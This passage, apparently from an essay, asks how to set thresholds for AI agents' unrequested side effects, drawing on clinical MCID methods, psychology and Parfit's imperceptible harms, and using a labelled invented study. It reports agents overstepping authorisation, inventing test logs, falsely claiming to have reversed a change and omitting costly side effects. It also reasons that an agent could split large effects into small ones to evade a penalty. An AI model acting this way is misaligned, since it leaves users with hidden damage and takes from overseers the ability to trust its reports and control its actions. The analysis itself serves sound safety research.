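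AI models did most of the judging. Two models wrote the tests and scored 1,046 candidate tasks, and Chen and colleagues kept the 150 with the highest scores. Three people then reviewed a sample that included 25 of the 150. A majority of the reviewers accepted 21 of the 25 (84%) as valid. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be between about 65% and 94%. The reviewers also agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.54).

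Those reviewers were instructed to reject a task if the supposed harm was trivial and had no credible consequence for safety, the data or the user's control. Chen and colleagues set this rough threshold of importance, and the reviewers applied it to other people's hypothetical files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a finer scale, from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a database that a business is using scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An AI model graded coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action, on a separate scale. Separating the two is sensible because whether an action was authorised doesn't determine how much harm it does.

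The examples on Anthropic's scale combine how far the damage spreads with how hard it is to reverse. They are easy to understand, but they come from the company, which reports no comparison between the model's grades and the views of the users whose sessions the model graded. The scale gives the loss of a scratch file a 0, for example, but a user who kept a week's notes in that file would grade the loss higher.

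### Asking the user to approve everything

A developer could avoid this grading by having the agent ask before every action, so that users apply their own standards. Many coding agents have worked this way. But Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

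A test with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

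These figures should be discounted somewhat. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm, and people guarding their own files may be more careful. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who had got through 50 requests may simply have been the quickest to click. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Still, more than six in seven testers approved a command meant to be obviously dangerous, and these objections seem unlikely to explain all of that. The decline is also what we would expect from OpenAI's warning about trivial confirmations.

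An agent can instead ask only about the riskier actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested this with three models on 115 of its harder tasks. The researchers told the agents to stop and ask before any change that would reach people outside the workspace or affect something the user hadn't named. This reduced the share of runs with unauthorised changes by 52 to 71%. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share of runs that met the goal also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%.

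Part of that loss is artificial, because nobody in the benchmark answers the agent's questions. A run that stops to ask about a clear request therefore counts as a failure, whereas a real user could reply in a few seconds. The question would still interrupt the user, and users who face many such questions may start saying yes by habit.

Telling the agents to list all their planned changes before making any had a smaller effect on both task success and unauthorised changes. Task success fell by 2 to 7 percentage points, and the fall in unauthorised changes was statistically clear for only one of the three models.

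SABENCH also counts unnecessary questions, because an agent that always asked would never overstep. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes of the 11 models, but it also stopped to ask in 17.3% of its runs on clear requests, more than any other model. Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 2.6%, but made unauthorised changes about twice as often. Which of the two is preferable depends on how much a user minds interruptions compared with unauthorised changes, and SABENCH doesn't measure how much users mind either.

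### What agents leave out of their reports

Reporting a side effect afterwards interrupts the user less than asking beforehand, but it works only if the report is accurate and complete. Al Hasan and Biswas found that in 86 of the 547 coding failures, the agent claimed to have done or checked something without evidence that it had. In 53, it produced false evidence, such as an invented test log. The two groups may overlap. The researchers call the first group "deception", but the word describes a pattern in what the agent wrote and doesn't imply that it meant to deceive.

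In one case, a developer told an agent to add new code to a live system without modifying any existing code. The agent altered a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer pointed this out, the agent falsely reported that it had reversed the change. A user who relied on that report would have looked for the fault somewhere else.

An agent can also leave a side effect out of its report. In the case of the $2,400 bill, the agent gave no warning about what its chosen database would cost, so the developer found out only from the bill.

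SABENCH and VeriHarm-Bench score only what the agent changed, not what it tells the user at the end, so neither would detect a false or incomplete report. An agent that comments on the wrong ticket and says so gets the same mark as one that doesn't mention it, although only the first gives the user a chance to delete the comment.

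## Could the same procedures set a threshold for an agent's side effects?

Researchers could run an anchor study on an AI agent's side effects much as they do on a treatment. They would need to measure the size of each effect and ask plainly whether it mattered. The resulting threshold could help an agent decide which effects to mention to its user, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which to ignore.

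### Thresholds in psychology and political science

Psychologists call their version of the threshold the smallest effect size of interest. In *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* (2021), Anvari and Lakens borrowed the global rating of change to find one for mood. They asked 775 people (Dutch students and British adults) to rate 20 feelings, such as "excited" and "upset", from 1 to 5, and again two or five days later. The second time, participants also rated how much more or less positive they felt than before, and how much more or less negative.

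Scores fell slightly even among people who said they felt the same, possibly because people tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer. Anvari and Lakens subtracted this change from the other groups' changes.

| Answer | Average change in score beyond that of people who felt "the same" |
|---|---|
| A little more positive | Positive feelings up by 0.26 |
| A little less positive | Positive feelings down by 0.39 |
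| A little more negative | Negative feelings up by 0.33 |
| A little less negative | Negative feelings down by 0.21 |

On both scales, scores changed about one and a half times as much among people who felt a little worse as among people who felt a little better. If the same were true of agents, unwelcome effects would need a different threshold from welcome ones.

Anvari (2023), in *Validity of the Anchor in Estimating the Smallest Subjectively Experienced Difference*, repeated the exercise with 903 people, one day apart. About half, chosen at random, gave the global rating before the questionnaire and the rest gave it after, but the order made little difference. The shorter gap did not solve the problem of recall error. In both studies, the ratings had almost no correlation with how people had felt the first time. Part of the link was hidden because people's scores on the two days were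 similar, and when Anvari allowed for this, earlier mood did affect the ratings. Anvari also points out that researchers have not yet tested the method's most basic assumption, that there is a smallest difference people experience at all.

Some psychologists have asked experts instead. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials and a procedure for choosing a threshold, and most were able to choose one. The procedure is therefore practical, but the thresholds experts choose may still be wrong.

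A country can't report whether it feels slightly more democratic, so Hanretty (2024), in *Minimal important differences in the social sciences, part 1*, starts from measurement error. The V-Dem project scores countries' democracy from 0 to 1 and publishes the uncertainty of each score. Hanretty applies the formula for the minimal detectable change to the most certain score, which gives 0.0055. Scores above 0.4 are less certain, and for them the figure rises to about 0.05. Britain's score has stayed between 0.84 and 0.88 since 2000, so by this standard none of its changes in that period would count. Hanretty proposes the minimal detectable change as a lower limit on what can be important, but accepts that this proposal is more controversial than the arithmetic.

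Hanretty (2024), in *Minimal important differences in the social sciences, part 2*, sets a threshold another way, using disagreements between V-Dem and a rival index called Polity. When Hanretty compared millions of pairs of countries and years, the two indexes disagreed in about 10% of pairs over which was more democratic. Hanretty argues that a researcher who is happy to use either index must regard a typical disagreement as unimportant. The median gap in the pairs where the indexes disagreed was 0.065 on V-Dem's scale, so 0.065 becomes the threshold. Hanretty calls the argument informal and does not know how often researchers are really indifferent.

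Neither of Hanretty's methods involves asking anyone whether a difference mattered. The people affected by an agent's side effects can often be asked, so the psychologists' approach is the better model.

### An invented study of an office agent

Suppose 150 people let an agent handle their email, calendars and support tickets for two weeks. This example and its numbers are invented.

A program lists each change the agent makes that the user did not request. *Task Success Is Not Enough* used such a program, but the benchmark's designers had written down in advance what each request permitted. In a real office nobody writes this down, so a person would have to check the list.

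The measure is the number of minutes needed to undo each change. On the same afternoon, users see a sample of the changes, with the records as they were before and after, and put them right while a timer runs. If a user would rather keep a change, a researcher undoes it on a copy, so that every change has a time. For each one, the user answers two questions that serve as anchors:

1. Did this matter to you? (Not at all, a little, a lot.)
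2. Would you have wanted to be told, or asked first? (Neither, told afterwards, asked first.)

Users can look at the records as they answer, so they rely less on memory. Half of them answer before undoing the change and half afterwards. The order hardly affected people's ratings of their mood, but someone who has just spent eight minutes on a repair may be more annoyed than someone who is about to start.

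The study should also cover several agents, some more careless than others. Vach and Saxer's simulations suggest that most estimators would give a higher threshold for a careless agent, and the researchers could check whether their own estimator does.

| Answer | Changes (invented) | Average minutes to undo (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not matter at all | 200 | 3 |
| Mattered a little | 200 | 8 |
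| Mattered a lot | 50 | 40 |
| No need to tell or ask | 150 | 2 |
| Wanted to be told afterwards | 200 | 6 |
| Wanted to be asked first | 100 | 27 |

The most common method in medicine would put the threshold at 8 minutes, the average for changes that mattered a little. That is too high, because some of the changes that users said mattered fall below the average. Subtracting 3 minutes, the average for changes that did not matter, would give 5 minutes. But the subtraction is meant to remove drift, and there is none here, because somebody would really spend those 3 minutes.

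A better choice is the time that is equally likely to occur in either group. If repair times in the two groups have the same bell-shaped spread, this is halfway between the averages:

(3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5 minutes

Real repair times would probably be skewed, with many short ones and a few very long ones, so researchers would need to fit a curve instead of relying on the halfway point. A value of 5.5 is adequate for this example.

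The same calculation for the other question gives thresholds of 4 minutes for telling the user and 16.5 minutes for asking first. A change that takes 5 minutes to undo therefore falls below the threshold for mattering but above the threshold for mentioning it in the agent's report.

The two questions can give different thresholds. Reading one line about a change takes a few seconds, which can be worthwhile even if the change turns out not to matter. A question beforehand interrupts the user and delays the work, so people would want one only for larger changes. The second question is therefore closer to the 1989 definition of the MCID, which tied importance to a change in what someone does.

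Users also already know how a change turned out when they say whether it mattered. Suppose the agent moves a contract to another folder and nobody needs it that day. The user may say the move didn't matter but still want the agent to ask next time, because somebody might have needed the contract urgently.

Before using any of these thresholds, the researchers should check that minutes are a sensible measure. Deleting the sender's copy of an embarrassing email to a client may take no time, but the client will still have the email. If many changes are like this, repair time will correlate only weakly with the answers, and a threshold in minutes will mean little. In the 2021 mood study, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.42, which would meet the standard set by Terwee and colleagues but not the one set by Devji and colleagues.

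Anvari and Lakens describe an alternative that would suit such cases. To find the smallest noticeable difference in attractiveness, researchers could show people two faces at once and ask how they compare. Users could likewise look at two of the agent's changes side by side and say which mattered more. They would not have to rely on memory, and researchers could include changes that cannot be undone.

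### When an agent needs a threshold

A dispute about health questionnaires raises the question of whether an agent's side effects need a threshold at all. Scores on the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about general health, already reflect how much people prefer one state of health to another. *Minimally Important Difference for EQ5D* describes two papers that disagree over whether researchers should estimate MCIDs for such scores. Its author co-wrote the paper that calls the practice incoherent. One review had found 840 such estimates in 90 studies.

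Repair time is like those scores in that even one minute of it is a loss to someone. If two plans do the task equally well, but one leaves the user with 4 minutes of repairs and the other leaves none, the agent should choose the second. It can compare the plans by counting the minutes, and treating anything under 5.5 minutes as zero would only make its choice worse.

Reporting is different because the agent either mentions a change or doesn't. It needs one cut-off for that decision and another for when to stop and ask. The study's second question covers both decisions, so the thresholds from that question are the useful ones.

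### Five tests of the 5.5-minute threshold

A developer might still use the first threshold as a filter, so that the agent loses reward only for changes that take at least 5.5 minutes to undo.

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes that each take 5 minutes to undo. None of them reaches the threshold, but undoing them all would take about 833 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work.

The total is based on the assumption that the losses add up, which they may not. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, warn that psychologists, who used to dismiss small effects too readily, are now in danger of accepting all effects as important. Of 48 papers they examined that cited a well-known defence of small effects, 31 used it to argue that some effect was important, and none considered any argument against. Small effects can grow through repetition or by setting off further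 effects, but they can also fade as people get used to them or act to counter them. One wrongly moved meeting can force six people to move others, while a colleague who has seen fifty stray ticket comments may skip the next one in a second. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that small effects always build up. The developer should therefore check the 833-hour figure against what happens in real offices, but has no reason to replace it with zero.

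Rare losses also disappear. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a document that takes a working day to recreate, the average loss is

480 minutes / 1,000 = 0.48 minutes

or 29 seconds. That is far below 5.5 minutes, yet over 10,000 runs about ten people will lose a day's work. Adding up the averages gives the correct total of 80 hours, and it is the threshold that turns this into nothing. Even the correct total leaves something out, since most people would think ten lost days worse than 10,000 delays of half a minute.

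An agent could also divide a large effect into small ones. Reorganising a shared folder all at once might take 40 minutes to undo. If the agent does it in eight steps that each take 5 minutes to undo, no step reaches the threshold and the agent loses no reward. The agent doesn't need to intend any deception, because training would favour whatever behaviour earned more reward. Medicine doesn't have this problem within the patient, since a disease doesn't adapt to the MCID. This prediction is based on how the penalty works, not on an experiment in which agents did this.

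Some of the people affected will be missing from the study. A colleague whom the agent drops from an invitation may never learn that the meeting took place, and a client who receives a stray email has not agreed to answer questions about it. Leaving them out would probably make side effects look less important than they are. The researchers could tell these people what happened and ask whether they mind, but telling them may itself make the harm bother them more.

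Finally, an unauthorised change can matter because it is a breach, even if it takes seconds to reverse. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts every change outside the authorisation boundary for this reason. When its requests were clear, agents overstepped most often in tasks where doing something extra could seem helpful, committing violations in 11.0% of runs. The rate was 7.8% in tasks with a look-alike target, such as a similar email from someone else, and 6.5% in tasks where a change could spread to other people or records.

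There are two arguments for counting small breaches. The first is that people who give an agent access to their mailbox can't check everything it does, so they rely on it to stay within what they asked for, even if no harm ever results from a breach. The second is that an agent that commits a harmless breach may also overstep where the damage is greater. This is plausible, but the benchmark did not test whether agents that commit small breaches go on to commit serious ones.

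### Parfit's imperceptible harms

The objection about many small effects has a long history in moral philosophy. Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake in moral mathematics to ignore an effect because it is very small or because nobody could notice it.

In one of Parfit's examples, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert. A thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart for the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once a hundred people have poured in their water, each man has a tenth of a pint and would not notice another thousandth. If unnoticeable benefits don't count, the other nine hundred people then have no reason to add their water, even though every man would get a full pint if they all did.

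Parfit's harmful version has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together, the presses leave the victims in severe pain.

A sceptic can reply that if a man can't tell the difference, his thirst isn't any less painful. Parfit answers this with an argument in four steps:

1. Suppose pain cannot become better or worse by an amount that the person could not notice.
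2. Then each man's thirst is at least as bad after 101 pints as it was after 100, at least as bad after 102 as after 101, and so on.
3. If "at least as bad as" carries over from each step to the next, his thirst after 1,000 pints is at least as bad as it was after 100.
4. That is absurd, so either the first assumption is false or "at least as bad as" does not carry over.

Parfit rejects the first assumption because people can be slightly wrong about how bad their own pain is. Anyone who keeps that assumption must accept that a series of acts can make a person's pain much worse even though no single act does. Each act could then be wrong because it belongs to the series. Parfit concludes that ignoring such acts is a mistake either way.

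It is harder to say what makes each act wrong. Suppose only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. His pressing the button has the same effect as on any other day. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong but knew that many people disagreed, so in 1984 he preferred to appeal to what the torturers do together. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft written four years later, Parfit (1988) withdrew that appeal and argued that the effects of single acts are enough to explain the wrong.

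Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of others, but finds all three of his main arguments highly questionable, including the claim that pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice.

Later critics concentrate on whether one person's act makes any difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, notes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, seem to have no grounds for condemning my act if the result would have been the same without it. Kagan answers that some act in the series must pass a tipping point, so each person risks causing the harm. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, objects that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that others have a chance too small to matter in practice. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, also rejects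 the appeal to expected consequences. Gunnemyr adds that the tipping point may itself be imperceptible, in which case passing it would do no harm if only perceptible differences matter.

One response does not require finding a tipping point. In *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, Spiekermann (2014) argues that people act wrongly when they ignore the risk that their act will combine with others to produce an effect somebody perceives.

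Most of this dispute does not affect the case against the 5.5-minute filter, because five minutes of repairs is a small loss that anyone would notice. Parfit observed that the claim is less controversial for losses that are merely trivial, as when each commuter wastes a little of every other commuter's time.

The developer is also in a different position from the torturers. Each of them decides only whether to press one button, so each can say that the victims would suffer just as much without him. A developer who puts a threshold into an agent makes a single decision that governs all 10,000 changes. The total changes with that decision, so the developer can't claim that it makes no difference. (A user who runs the agent once is closer to the single torturer, and for that user the philosophers' problem remains.)

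Parfit's draft also explains when an extra act has no effect. If the water cart is already full, another pint just spills. Similarly, if a colleague has stopped reading ticket comments, one more won't affect them. But an earlier comment may have made them stop, and they may since have missed something important. A developer who wants to add up small effects has to find out whether each one does about the same harm or most of the harm comes at some point in the series.

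Parfit treats small chances in the same way. Suppose nuclear engineers ignored any risk of one in a million or less, and each of a reactor's many components had a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe. With many reactors, it would not take many days to run that risk a million times. The agent that destroys one document in every thousand runs poses the same problem, with much less at stake.

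### Rules to add to the threshold

Developers could deal with many of these failures by adding other rules. The table lists four of these rules and the closest tests of each. None of those tests used a threshold based on how much users minded a side effect.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on total repair time | Many small effects, and large effects in small pieces | Overman and Bayati kept agents' rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target in coding tasks and games |
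| A list of effects that always count | Rare grave losses, and breaches | In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling agents to ask before riskier changes roughly halved unauthorised changes or better, but fewer runs met the goal |
| Limits from trade-off interviews | Effects weighed without the agent's benefits | Researchers have used these interviews for drugs and surgery |
| Thresholds for each user and setting | Averages that suit few people | Saisubramanian and Zilberstein found that people differ in which robot side effects they would tolerate |

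Suppose the limit is 30 minutes of repairs a week for each person affected (another invented number). Six changes that each take 5 minutes to repair would reach it, so an agent couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a 40-minute reorganisation into eight steps. Each person's total has to include repairs caused by every agent, because otherwise ten colleagues' agents could each leave the same client with 30 minutes of repairs.

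A limit for each person would still miss the total loss of 833 hours if the 10,000 changes affected 10,000 different people, because each would lose only 5 minutes. The developer also needs a limit on the total across all users. Both limits share a weakness with slack, because an agent may treat the whole allowance as available to use.

Serious effects need a rule that doesn't depend on average minutes. Drug regulators use a fixed list of serious outcomes, and a developer could write a similar one for office agents. It might include deleting something without a backup, spending money, changing who has access to a file, and sending private information outside the firm. The agent would have to ask before doing any of these on purpose, even if the repair would be quick.

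Accidents are harder to cover, since almost any action has some tiny chance of ending badly. The rule needs a cut-off for that chance, which should depend on how often the agent will run. If the chance of a loss is one in a thousand per run, a single run will probably be fine, but a thousand runs have a 63% chance of at least one loss. A long list would also bring back approval fatigue, so it should contain only effects that justify the interruption.

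A trade-off interview would include the agent's benefits, which the question "did this matter to you?" leaves out. An interviewer could tell a user that the agent saves 60 minutes a week, and ask whether it would still be worth using if it made one unrequested change a week that took 5 minutes to undo. The interviewer would then raise the number of changes until the user said no. Someone who accepts four changes but refuses five will put up with 20 minutes of repairs to save an hour. The interviewer could repeat the questions for changes that a client would see, and the user might well refuse even one.

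Thresholds should also vary with the user and the setting. Anvari and Lakens warn against using their figures in all future studies, and recommend estimating a threshold for each measure in the population that will use it. A law firm and a student society may want very different reports from the same agent. If there are no data for a new setting, a panel could choose a starting value with a procedure like the one Riesthuis and colleagues tried.

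A user can reasonably decide to tolerate more disturbance to their own files, but that doesn't give the agent permission to disturb a client. A developer could let users adjust the threshold only for changes that affect nobody else, and set the threshold for other changes with help from people who receive what agents send.

### What a monitor can detect

Half a standard deviation would not work as a threshold for an agent's side effects, because it would allow larger effects from an agent whose effects varied more. The minimal detectable change is a better candidate, because a developer can't enforce a rule about effects that no monitor can detect.

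Suppose a program estimates how long each change would take to undo, with a standard error of 3 minutes. For two changes, the estimates would have to differ by

1.96 × √2 × 3 = 8.3 minutes

before random error became an unlikely explanation. The program therefore couldn't reliably tell a 3-minute change from an 8-minute one, and a threshold of 5.5 minutes would often put single changes on the wrong side. Averages are more precise. If the errors are independent, the averages of two groups of 36 changes need to differ by only 1.4 minutes. The developer could use the program to compare two versions of an agent long before it was good enough to judge one change. Hanretty makes the same point about democracy scores, where the average for a region of 36 countries has a minimal detectable change one-sixth as large as a single country's.

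For some effects, random error is hardly a problem. The checker in *Task Success Is Not Enough* reads changes directly from the record of the agent's actions, but it can find only what that record contains. If an agent pasted a client's details into a web form and the monitor recorded only changes to files, the monitor would miss the leak.

That leak would still matter, so detectability can't serve as a lower limit on importance. Hanretty recognises this problem in estimates of deaths from the conflict in Iraq, which run from 26,000 to 1.0 million. If that whole range were measurement error, a difference of several thousand deaths would be too small to detect and therefore, under the proposed rule, too small to be important. Hanretty thinks this is wrong and suggests that researchers should count the deaths more accurately. Likewise, a developer whose monitor can't detect leaks should improve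 it, or keep the agent away from the client's details until the monitor can.

Hanretty's argument from indifference would also need to change before it suited agents. Two obvious measures of a side effect are the minutes needed to undo it and the number of items it alters. Forty renamed files may take only one command to restore, while one email to the wrong person can't be taken back, so a developer has no good reason to be indifferent between the two measures. Hanretty suggests that researchers could instead study such disagreements to work out which measure they prefer. A developer could pick out pairs of changes in an agent's records that the measures rank differently, and ask the people affected which change they would rather have avoided.
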